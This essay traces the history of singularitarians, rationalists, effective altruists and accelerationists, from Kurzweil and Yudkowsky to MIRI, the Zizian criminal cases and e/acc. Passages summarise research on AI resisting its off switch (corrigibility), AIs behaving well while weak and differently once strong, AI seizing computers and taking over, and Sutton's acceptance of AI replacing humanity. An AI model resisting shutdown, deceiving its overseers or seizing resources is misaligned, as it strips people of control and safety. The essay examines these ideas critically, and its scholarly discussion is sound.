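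Kurzweil bases his forecasts on the exponential growth of computing power. He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to follow in 2045. Such forecasts depend heavily on the rate of growth. If the amount of computing a thousand dollars buys doubles every year, it will be about a trillion times greater in 2045 than in 2005. If it doubles every two years, it will be only about a million times greater. Yudkowsky considered the software the hard part, and growth in computing power doesn't show that anyone will know how to write it.

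Kurzweil expects people to merge with superintelligence rather than confront it as something separate. He predicts that tiny devices in the bloodstream will connect people's brains to computers, and that the artificial part of their thinking will gradually outgrow the biological part. He discusses the dangers of AI, but he expects it to grow out of human society and carry that society's values, so he thinks the best protection is for people to practise tolerance and respect for liberty now. This protection works only if the merger keeps pace with progress in AI. A program can be copied in an afternoon, while a brain implant requires surgery and clinical trials, so a superintelligence that isn't part of anybody could easily come first.

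Kurzweil also helped bring the word "Singularity" into business. In 2008 he and Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize competitions, founded Singularity University at a NASA research park in Silicon Valley. The school, which is not an accredited university, taught graduate students, and later mostly executives, about technologies that improve exponentially, and encouraged them to start companies that might help a billion people. Its courses focused on how to benefit from rapid change and gave little attention to controlling a superintelligence.

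The label never caught on outside these circles. Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014) observed that few people were willing to call themselves singularitarians. Those who still use the label often mean something even milder. For instance, Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* uses it for a set of answers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the common sense and general knowledge of a human. The first answer is that AGI is possible.

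### Goertzel, Legg and the case for building it

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel stayed closer to the singularitarian outlook of 2000. He had run an AI company, Webmind, and did more than anyone to popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). He praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it appeared and was for a time the Singularity Institute's director of research. But he wanted to build AGI soon and in the open, and in 2008 he started OpenCog, an open-source project to build it.

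In a 2010 essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", Goertzel disputed the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He complained that the Institute had never published a careful argument for this. He also doubted that such a proof was possible, and thought researchers would learn how to give machines good values by building simple ones and studying how they behave. When Yudkowsky announced that he was not ready to build anything, Goertzel commented that thinking about AI because you cannot yet build it is just theoretical AI research.

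His first complaint was fair, since the Institute's case was scattered over hundreds of blog posts. His experimental method is how engineers normally make things safe. But it becomes unreliable if a machine behaves well while it is weak and differently once it is strong, because the small experiments would then make the machine look safer than it is.

Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, raised a different objection in a comment on the same Yudkowsky post. He argued that the Institute was unlikely to finish first because it was one small group among many, had set itself a harder version of the problem, and was using fewer of the available methods. If somebody else finished first, he thought, the Institute's work was unlikely to affect the future. He also thought that anyone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things.

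This was essentially the argument of the 2000 plan, with reckless AI projects in place of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness is not a part you can add to a finished AI: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, added that there is no point in being first unless you know the result will be good. Legg was right about who would be first. It is less clear whether the loser's work is wasted, since the winner might adopt it, as a later commenter suggested.

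### The Institute, the Summits and Thiel

In its first years the Singularity Institute was little more than Yudkowsky and a few donors. Its aim changed with his opinions, from building a seed AI quickly to working out how anyone could build one safely. In 2005 it moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where it found the kind of supporter the plan of 2000 had described in Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and early investor in Facebook, who eventually gave more than a million dollars. Yudkowsky had also predicted this pattern, writing that even charities that appeal for small donations typically get 80% of their funds from a few large donors.

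Thiel and Kurzweil also helped the Institute start the Singularity Summit, a public conference that first met at Stanford University in 2006 and then met every year until 2012. Its speakers used the word "Singularity" in all its senses. Kurzweil presented his curves, Yudkowsky warned of the dangers, and sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter explained their doubts.

The Summit helped DeepMind, a London company that became one of the strongest AI developers, find early funding, although the Institute by then regarded hasty AI development as the chief danger to humanity. Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. That summer he and Hassabis spoke at the Summit in San Francisco, where they hoped to meet Thiel, a donor to the Institute. His venture fund became one of their first investors. The founders already had their own plan for the company,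 which followed Legg's view of the race rather than Yudkowsky's. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

The activists and Kurzweil's followers separated at the end of 2012, when the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University. Soon afterwards, the Institute dropped "Singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### Is it a religion?

Critics call the Singularity "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven before a final period of suffering on Earth. In his history of the techno-millennial imagination, James Hughes treated singularitarianism as a form of millennialism, the expectation that the present world will soon end and a perfect one begin. He saw the hope of rescue by a friendly AI as its messianic element. He also thought that violence between movements, religious or secular, becomes more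 likely when several of them each believe that the future of humanity depends on them.

He can find plenty to quote in the early texts. Yudkowsky named one of his principles Apotheosis, which means becoming a god, and wrote that he was working to end death, cruelty and poverty permanently. Worley expected something as close to Utopia as possible and called the Singularity inevitable. Several singularitarians also expected a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as the world's operating system and prevent evil AIs from arising. Journalists also noticed the resemblance to religion. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* introduces Yudkowsky by comparing him to the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. The interviewer considers both men clever but finds these beliefs of theirs preposterous.

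Singularitarians answered that theirs was a prediction about machines. Earlier drafts of the LessWrong entry, which the Alignment Forum keeps, argue that the movement has no authoritarian dogma, compulsory text or mystical beliefs, and that believers gain no long-term benefit that others do not. The last point distinguishes the Singularity from the rapture, in which only the faithful ascend. It also follows from Globalism, under which the Singularity is for everyone equally. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky imagined an unusual kind of saviour, a good superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when people no longer need it, although he did not think he had the right to program this wish into a superintelligence.

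Another way to test the charge is to look at how members responded when they turned out to be wrong. Worley claimed that most of them attached little emotion to their beliefs and would admit it when they had no answer to a critic. Yudkowsky went further by abandoning the doctrine that had justified his life's work, publishing his reasons and calling his former self stupid, which leaders of millennial sects seldom do. But he still believed that a few gifted people could save the world. In 2000 he thought programmers could do it by building a superintelligence quickly, and in 2008 he thought researchers could do it by building one correctly. Hughes objected to this belief because it leaves the rest of humanity with nothing to do but wait.

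## The rationalists and their link to effective altruism

When Yudkowsky concluded that he was not ready to build an AI, he still had to convince other people that building one carelessly could kill everybody. Many dismissed the idea for reasons that had little to do with computers. Some assumed that a very clever machine would be kind, as he once had. Others pictured a robot slave in revolt and rejected the idea as silly without thinking further. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), he wrote that people need slightly more rationality than usual to see the point of certain causes. He counted his own among them, so he set out to teach reasoning first.

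Much of Yudkowsky's material came from the psychology of judgment. In a chapter for the collection on catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited in 2008, he retold an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with the same suspension. The second group gave the higher probability, although a suspension with an invasion cannot be likelier than a suspension for any reason. The vivid details in films about AI exploit the same weakness, and viewers who reject one film's story may think they have rejected the general danger. The lesson applies equally to Yudkowsky's own detailed stories of how an AI might take over.

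### From a blog to workshops

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog with support from the Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily for about two years. Readers call the resulting essays the Sequences, and his institute collected more than 300 of them in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015). The early essays explain what a belief is for. Yudkowsky thought that if two people disagree but expect to see exactly the same things happen, they should ask whether they disagree about anything. Later essays deal with evolution, the mind and ethics, and lead back to AI. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a machine with nearly the right goals could still produce a worthless future. For example, an AI that had almost all human values but lacked the dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

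Yudkowsky started LessWrong in early 2009 so that other people could write too. Members vote on one another's posts and comments, and the votes add up to a "karma" score. Many readers arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he published online between 2010 and 2015, in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. The site declined in the mid-2010s as its best writers left for their own blogs, most notably Slate Star Codex, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. A new team rebuilt it in 2017, and it is now one of the main places where researchers discuss alignment.

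Reading about biases does not cure them, so several members founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012 to hold workshops. Participants learned to imagine that a plan had failed and ask why. In another exercise, "double crux", two people who disagree look for a claim on which both their positions depend, and then discuss that claim. CFAR compared participants' answers before a workshop and about a year later and found improvements in life satisfaction, among other things. The study had no control group, so the workshops may not have caused the improvements. In 2016 CFAR announced that it would focus on helping people think about AI risk, which had been Yudkowsky's original purpose.

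### Updating and calibration

Rationalists treat a belief as a probability that evidence should change by a definite amount. Suppose a job applicant thinks she has a 20% chance of being hired, and the company then asks for her references, as it does for 90% of the people it hires and 30% of those it rejects. Out of 100 applicants like her, the company will hire 20 and ask 18 of them for references. It will reject 80 and ask 24 of them. So 18 of the 42 applicants asked for references will be hired, and her chance is now about 43%.

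The shortcut is Bayes' theorem in the form of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Her old odds of being hired were 1 to 4. The request is three times as likely if the company will hire her as if it won't, so her new odds are 3 to 4, which is better than before but still below even. Rationalists call this change in her odds updating.

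Calibration is a check on whether a forecaster's probabilities can be trusted. If she makes 50 forecasts of about 40%, roughly 20 should come true. If only eight do, her probabilities are too high and she should lower similar forecasts in future. Calibration alone does not make her a good forecaster, because anyone can achieve it by saying 50% about every coin toss.

Neither practice settles an argument about superintelligence. An applicant who began at 50% would reach 75% on the same evidence, and a company could check its hiring records to see which starting figure was sensible, but nobody has records of past superintelligences. Nor can anyone score forecasts of human extinction, which would happen only once and leave no one to check them. Rationalists can therefore follow the method faithfully and still disagree widely about AI.

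### What Yudkowsky kept of transhumanism

In *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007), Yudkowsky presented transhumanism as ordinary decency without exceptions. Most people agree that you should pull a six-year-old girl off a railway track and that doctors should cure a disease that threatens a middle-aged man, but they become doubtful when the patient is very old and the disease is ageing. Yudkowsky thought this doubt required an extra rule that life stops being good after a certain age, and he saw no reason for that rule. He made the same argument about intelligence. If it is good to protect a boy from a brain disease that would lower his IQ from 120 to 110, it is also good to raise his sister's from 110 to 120.

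Simplicity is a weaker guide in ethics than in physics. An exception to a simple moral rule may reflect a real problem, such as rulers who never die crowding out the young, and Bostrom had already shown that some enhancements only help one person get ahead of another. Yudkowsky could answer that we should weigh these drawbacks, but that they do not make a longer life bad for the person who lives it.

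The essay's argument does not depend on a political theory or a date for the Singularity. Yudkowsky had given up the haste he had shown in 2000 but still wanted to end ageing and involuntary death. He and Robin Hanson had signed up for cryonics, and they recommend it in a postscript to the book of their debate on AI.

### The debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about an intelligence explosion in 1998 and again on Overcoming Bias in November 2008. Haggstrom (2013) describes the scenario in dispute, an intelligence explosion that lasts perhaps weeks or even hours and ends with an AI clever enough to take over the world. "Foom" became the nickname for such an explosion.

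Hanson expected rapid change, but he disputed that one project could leave everyone else behind. He roughly estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

Hanson began with UberTool, an imaginary company that owns a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements secret and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor to believe the plan. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Hanson thought that if any group could have taken off by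 improving its own tools, it was this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about why. Hanson thought a useful tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He argued that an AI project would be in the same position, and that its rivals would copy its advances as information leaked.

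Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had left out the most important part. Better tools made Engelbart's team more productive, but the people designing the next tools still had the same brains. An AI that rewrites itself would improve the designer. He compared this with human evolution, in which fairly small changes from the chimpanzee brain gave humans control of the planet. He also argued that steady growth would require a coincidence, because each improvement would have to trigger almost exactly one more. He added that an AI could seize poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against its competitors, an option Engelbart did not have.

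Hanson's side answers the argument from coincidence by pointing out that science and industry have improved their own methods for two centuries without stopping or exploding, because researchers spend more effort as discoveries get harder. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had set the pace throughout. They also differed about what intelligence consists of. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts, because he thought a mind depends mostly on a large store of knowledge. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into how minds work to matter much more.

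An economist writing at Econlib in 2013 doubted that superintelligence was possible, on the grounds that observation teaches more about the world than imagination, but sided with Hanson if it was. AI development since then has looked more like Hanson's picture than a breakthrough in a basement. Large language models learn from a huge stock of human writing, and companies spend billions of dollars on chips and thousands of engineers to train them. Several companies have stayed close together, each copying the others' methods within months.

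Other results favour Yudkowsky. Hanson expected people to scan and copy human brains before they could write an AI of comparable ability, and no one is close to doing that. A fairly simple program with general learning methods can handle translation, mathematics and programming, whereas Cyc's hand-entered facts contributed almost nothing. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games and within three days surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky cited this as evidence for fast local gains, and Hanson replied that Go is a narrow task. Yudkowsky has since admitted that deep learning advanced faster and became general earlier than he had suggested to Hanson.

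These results do not settle the central question. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an entry in a wiki hostile to him, quotes a later statement of Hanson's objection. Hanson finds it implausible that one machine, built with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could go in weeks from losing to a single human with ordinary tools to taking over the world. Nobody has seen such a jump, but people still direct AI research, so the evidence so far cannot show what will happen once machines direct it.

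### From proofs to a treaty

After changing its name in January 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked mainly on mathematics that might one day help someone build a safe AI. It thought that tinkering with existing programs would not show how a far smarter one would behave.

*Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues (2015), is a good example because its problem is easy to state. A machine that earns 10 points for finishing its job and none if someone switches it off has a reason to disable the switch. If its designers award 12 points for being switched off, it has a reason to provoke them into switching it off. If they make both outcomes worth 10, the machine will not interfere, but it will not repair a broken switch or build one into its successor. Soares and his colleagues found no rule that gave the right behaviour in every case.

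MIRI proved some interesting theorems, particularly about how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Meanwhile, companies made rapid progress with neural networks, whose inner workings no theorem described. From 2018 MIRI kept much of its work secret to avoid speeding up dangerous projects. At the end of 2020 it announced that its newer line of research had largely failed.

Yudkowsky became openly pessimistic. In April 2022 he wrote that humanity would probably not solve alignment in time and should at least try to die with dignity. A year later, in *Time* magazine, he asked governments to shut down all large training runs and to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the ban, even by air strike. MIRI announced in early 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Yudkowsky and Soares, by then MIRI's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds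 It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which became a bestseller.

The book's argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers grow modern AIs by adjusting billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right. They do not write the AI's goals and cannot read them.
2. Training therefore produces goals that nobody chose. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and humans invented contraception.
3. An AI with strange goals would have uses for the Earth's matter and energy, and keeping people alive would rarely be the best of them.
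4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, so its makers would have no second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no company or country should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They propose an international treaty that would put powerful chips under supervision. The limit outside monitored sites could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training. Yudkowsky had once planned to move his AI project abroad if politicians interfered with it, but he now wants politicians to block such projects in every country.

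Many rationalists accept the first two steps but reject the certainty of the title. Paul Christiano, who worked with Yudkowsky's institute before leading alignment research at OpenAI, expects progress to be gradual enough for people to observe failures and correct them, with help from AIs that are not yet superhuman. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, studies how to get useful work from AIs that might be plotting against their users. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, a magazine close to the movement, complained that the book depends on a sudden jump in ability but hardly argues for one. The dispute with Hanson was about the same issue. If AI improves in small steps, its makers may have many attempts at alignment before one has to succeed.

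Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that small steps help only if weak systems fail in ways that resemble the failures of strong ones. An AI too weak to seize power gives little evidence of what it would do if it could. Christiano and Shlegeris consider this a difficult research problem, while MIRI considers it a reason to stop developing more powerful AI.

### Effective altruism and the money

Effective altruism initially focused on poverty. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In New York, two former hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had already founded GiveWell to find the charities that do the most good per dollar. Rationalists were natural allies because they also distrusted warm feelings as a guide to action, and many people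 joined both movements. The movements are still distinct, since rationalists need not give to charity and effective altruists may care only about a cause such as malaria.

Longtermism led part of the effective altruism movement to shift its focus from malaria to AI. If people who will live in the distant future matter as much as people alive today, preventing extinction might be worth more than almost any other good deed. GiveWell's best charities save a life for roughly $5,000. If $1 billion spent on AI safety reduced the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 of the eight billion people alive today in expectation, at $1,250 each. If ten trillion people could live in the future, the cost would fall to about $1 per life.

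The result depends on how much the money reduces the risk, which nobody knows. If the same money reduces it by only one in ten million, each present life saved costs $1.25 million, and malaria nets are far better. Someone who also counts future people gets $1,000 per life and still prefers AI safety. Critics of longtermism object that anyone who assumes a large enough future population can get the answer they want from any guess above zero. Supporters reply that the risk is not tiny. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the next century, against about one in a million for an asteroid or comet. At one in ten, people would have reason to worry for their own sake, even if they didn't count future generations.

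Karnofsky was sceptical at first. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong and declined to recommend it to donors. He suggested that people would build AIs as tools, like a map program that shows the best route while the user drives. He later changed his mind about the size of the risk. By then he was helping to run Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

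Money from effective altruists turned AI safety research from a hobby into a profession. Open Philanthropy granted $5.5 million in 2016 to start a centre for safe AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and $55 million in 2019 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new think tank in Washington. It also supported Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, as well as Redwood Research and programmes that train young researchers. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined the company's board. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and long-standing donor to MIRI, led the first investment in Anthropic in 2021.

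People who feared AI helped fund two of the companies that MIRI now wants governments to stop. They reasoned that if someone was going to build advanced AI, it should be someone careful who employed safety researchers. MIRI's supporters think this added another competitor to the race. Both views may be right, because a company can do valuable safety research and speed up its rivals at the same time.

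Dependence on a few donors also hurt the movement when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had gone into finance to earn money for good causes after a conversation with MacAskill, and his foundation's Future Fund had committed more than $100 million that year, much of it to longtermist projects. The fund's staff resigned, and some charities had to return their grants. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers. MacAskill and other leaders condemned the fraud and pointed out that they had long warned against doing harm for the greater good. Critics replied that a movement that makes such bold calculations should have examined its largest new donor more closely.

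### Deference and insularity

Critics often accuse rationalists and effective altruists of copying the opinions of a few leaders. This would be a serious fault by the rationalists' own standards. If a hundred people give AI a high chance of killing everyone because Yudkowsky does, their opinions together count as only one piece of evidence.

In 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had imagined it but had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. This made "Roko's basilisk" famous and made the site look like a sect. But members evidently reward criticism, at least when the critic writes in their style. Karnofsky's attack on the institute became one of the site's most popular posts up to that time, and Christiano's long list of disagreements with Yudkowsky was also very popular.

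Critics also complain that the rationalist community is insular. The Sequences gave it its own vocabulary, and many members in Berkeley live, work and date within the community. Outsiders may have to read hundreds of essays before members accept that they understand the argument. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in 2021 that secrecy and constant talk of the end of the world had contributed to mental breakdowns, including her own. Other members disputed how far MIRI was to blame. The charge of insularity has become weaker on AI risk itself, because people who did not learn about AI from LessWrong now share the concern. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

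### The Zizians

The worst accusations concern a small group that broke away from the rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Outsiders named the group after Ziz, the online name of Jack LaSota, whom the authorities describe as its leader. Associated Press' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) links its members to six deaths since 2022 and describes them as young computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. Two of the six dead were members of the group.

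LaSota had attended rationalist events and drew on the community's ideas. Yudkowsky had worked on a decision theory in which you choose as if you were deciding for everyone who reasons like you. Part of its appeal is that blackmailers have no reason to target someone known never to give in. Journalists who have read LaSota's blog describe a much harsher version, in which one must always resist and escalate. This does not follow from the theory, since such a policy deters only people who know about it and believe it.

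Rationalists reply that the group had turned against them before any of the deaths. In 2019 several members protested at a campground in Sonoma County where CFAR was holding an event. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) says the decline of one of them, the former mathematics student Alexander Leatham, began with her arrest there. Some rationalists had also publicly warned others about LaSota. Tens of thousands of people have read the same essays without hurting anyone, so reading them is not enough to cause violence. It is still fair to ask whether a community that praises people for following arguments to strange conclusions notices soon enough when someone is in danger.

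Most of the criminal cases were still open in November 2026, and the defendants who have answered the charges deny them. The first case dates from 2022, when tenants allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, in Vallejo, California. He survived, and one of the group died of a gunshot wound. Courthouse News reported that Leatham and Suri Dao would go on trial in October 2025 over the attack and the death, but both were still awaiting trial in January 2026. Lind was killed in January 2025, before he could testify, and prosecutors have charged another alleged member with his murder.

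Rita and Richard Zajko died in their Pennsylvania home on New Year's Eve 2022. In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder (Ramer 2026, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*). She has denied it and suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. According to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*, the evidence includes shell casings from her yard in Vermont that match those at the scene, as well as text messages. The district attorney admitted that he had no "smoking gun" and did not yet know who else had taken part.

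In Vermont, prosecutors are seeking the death penalty against Teresa Youngblut, who has pleaded not guilty to murdering the border agent David Maland during a traffic stop on 20 January 2025. Agents shot and killed her companion, Felix Bauckholt, a German citizen. The agents said they had stopped the car because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) reports the defence's claim that the agents already knew the visa was valid and decided to detain the pair on suspicion of smuggling people. *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'* (Keays, 2026) reports that in September the judge complained about the slow exchange of evidence and set the next hearing for 23 November.

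Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. Police arrested her in Maryland in February 2025 with Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank, and all three faced state trespassing, weapons and drug charges. Ngo says in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, an article for a partisan right-wing outlet, that LaSota's state case was suspended in August 2026. She has pleaded not guilty to a separate federal charge of possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive. Fenton (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, that she would represent herself.

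## Accelerationists and successionists

While Yudkowsky and his allies turned against building superintelligence, others kept or rediscovered the enthusiasm he had given up. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. Successionists think AI may rightly replace humanity as the leading form of intelligent life. Some people hold both views, but neither implies the other. An investor may want fast progress because he expects AI to serve people, and a successionist may prefer to go slowly so that humanity gets a good replacement.

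### Effective accelerationism

Accelerationism began in the 1990s with the British philosopher Nick Land, who described capitalism as a process that uses people to build a superintelligence and then no longer needs them. Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes the philosopher Vincent Lê, who thinks Land's ideas differ radically from most accelerationism today. The left-wing writers Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams used the word for a plan to automate work and give everyone a basic income.

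Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took shape on Twitter in 2022. Its name is a parody of "effective altruism". Its basic text is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published that July. Both names are pseudonyms, and "Beff Jezos" is the physicist Guillaume Verdon.

Jezos and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation". When an outside source keeps supplying energy, as the sun does to the Earth, matter can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing the energy and giving it off as heat. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe favours life, because living things consume energy and make copies of themselves that consume more. In their view, intelligence helps living things find energy. They also see companies and states as "meta-organisms" made up of many minds, and capitalism as a form of intelligence,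 because markets move resources to the useful meta-organisms. They want to speed this process up, which they call following the "will of the universe".

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, identifies this supposed law of progress as the core of e/acc. The physics does not support it. The theory behind England's work includes an equation of this kind:

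probability of a change ÷ probability of its exact reversal = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy that the change produces, and *k* is a constant of nature. A burning log produces a lot of entropy, so smoke and ash practically never turn back into a log. But the equation compares burning only with its reversal, not with other things that could happen to the log, such as becoming a table. It also doesn't give the speed of a change. At ordinary pressure, graphite is thermodynamically more stable than diamond, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. Accelerationists need a law that predicts which future will arrive and how fast, and this equation doesn't predict either.

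### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the universe did tend towards greater intelligence, it would not follow that people ought to help. One reader of the Notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should feed younger living things. Thermodynamics also implies that the universe will eventually run out of usable energy and the stars will go out, but nobody has a duty to put them out sooner. If people cannot resist a tendency, their help is unnecessary, and if they can, they need a reason other than the tendency itself for not resisting it.

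An accelerationist can repair the argument by adding that conscious intelligence is good and more of it is better. Jezos and bayeslord evidently believe this, since they want consciousness to spread to the stars. But the argument then depends on a moral claim, and they still have to show that faster AI development leads to more consciousness. They expect unconscious "zombie" intelligences to lose out to conscious ones, but give no evidence. If they are wrong, competition could fill the universe with efficient but unconscious machines.

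Another possible repair is the practical argument that anyone who refuses to build AI will lose to someone who does, as Vinge had argued about bans. This is a better argument, but it is only a reason to keep up with rivals, and an enforceable treaty that bound all of them would remove that reason.

A commenter on LessWrong's *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* argues that Verdon would not accept an AI that kills everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worse by his own standard. The commenter thinks the real disagreement is over whether markets will align AI without anyone's help.

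Jezos and bayeslord argue that rules which make everyone behave alike slow progress. They rely on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, that the more the members of a population differ in how fast they multiply, the faster their average growth rate rises. Suppose an industry has two equally large halves, and the firms in one double in size each year while the firms in the other do not grow. The industry grows by 50% in the first year. By then the growing firms have two thirds of the business, so in the second year it grows by 67%. If a regulator made every firm grow by exactly 50% a year, the industry's growth rate would stay at 50%. Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators use crude models of a chaotic system, and that information gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy.

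This argument adds mathematics to the Extropians' case for spontaneous order, and it fails in the same way when one firm's mistake is too large for anyone to learn from. Fisher's theorem is also about what multiplies, which need not be good for anyone. For example, a more contagious strain of influenza raises the average fitness of the virus. If civilisation is too chaotic for regulators to predict, accelerationists cannot know that their own policy will end well either.

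### Andreessen's manifesto

In 2023 e/acc gained a rich and famous ally in Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued that technology is the only endless source of growth, since populations shrink and natural resources are limited, and that markets direct technology to where people want it. He called markets and technology together the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he took from Land, and wanted to feed it intelligence and energy until physical goods become as cheap as pencils. He described a campaign against technology, waged under names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

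Andreessen described all this as neither political nor utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed on both counts in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer was right at least about the politics, since Andreessen names socialism and central planning as enemies.

Andreessen's harshest claim is that AI could save lives, so anyone who slows it down causes deaths that are "a form of murder". He counts the people who die waiting for a technology, as Max More did in the Proactionary Principle, but not the people a hastily built AI might kill, even though by his reasoning their deaths would be murder too.

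Andreessen also argues that people will always have jobs, because of comparative advantage. Even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others. But this does not guarantee a living wage. If a company can rent as much AI as it wants for $1 an hour, and the AI does in one hour what takes a person ten, the company will pay the person at most 10 cents an hour. Workers would do better if AI capacity were scarce and therefore expensive, but Andreessen wants it to become almost free. He also rejects a basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals" kept by the state.

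Much of this would have pleased the Extropians of 1995. Andreessen detests the precautionary principle, and his "patron saints" include Hayek and David Friedman, who were both on More's reading list. Verdon's computer hardware company is called Extropic. It had raised $14.1 million when *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* endorsed the movement. That article appeared in Turing Church, the newsletter of Giulio Prisco, who took part in the transhumanists' quarrels of 2009.

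The older movement cared more about the individual, and More valued technology for what it could do for people. Andreessen is close to More here, since he insists that "all the machines work for us" and hopes for 50 billion people or more. But Jezos and bayeslord, whom Andreessen lists among his saints, have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and compare insisting on a human future to insisting that the sun goes round the Earth.

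### Mind children

The idea that machines could be humanity's heirs owes much to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) names him and Ray Kurzweil as sources of today's technological utopianism. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a whole brain performs about 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected a supercomputer to match this by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s but did not think like people, which supports Yudkowsky's view that software was the harder problem.

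Moravec thought people might join the machines by uploading their minds. Otherwise they would live comfortably on the machines' work for a while and then fade away, as parents do once their children have grown up. He thought little would be lost, because the machines would inherit human culture and carry it into space.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025 for work on how machines learn from reward, still compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA.

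The comparison between AIs and children fails where his argument depends on it. Parents accept that their children will outlive them, but not that their children may kill them or the neighbours. Parents can do without an off switch partly because children share their nature and grow up among other people who restrain them. An AI may lack both that shared nature and those restraints.

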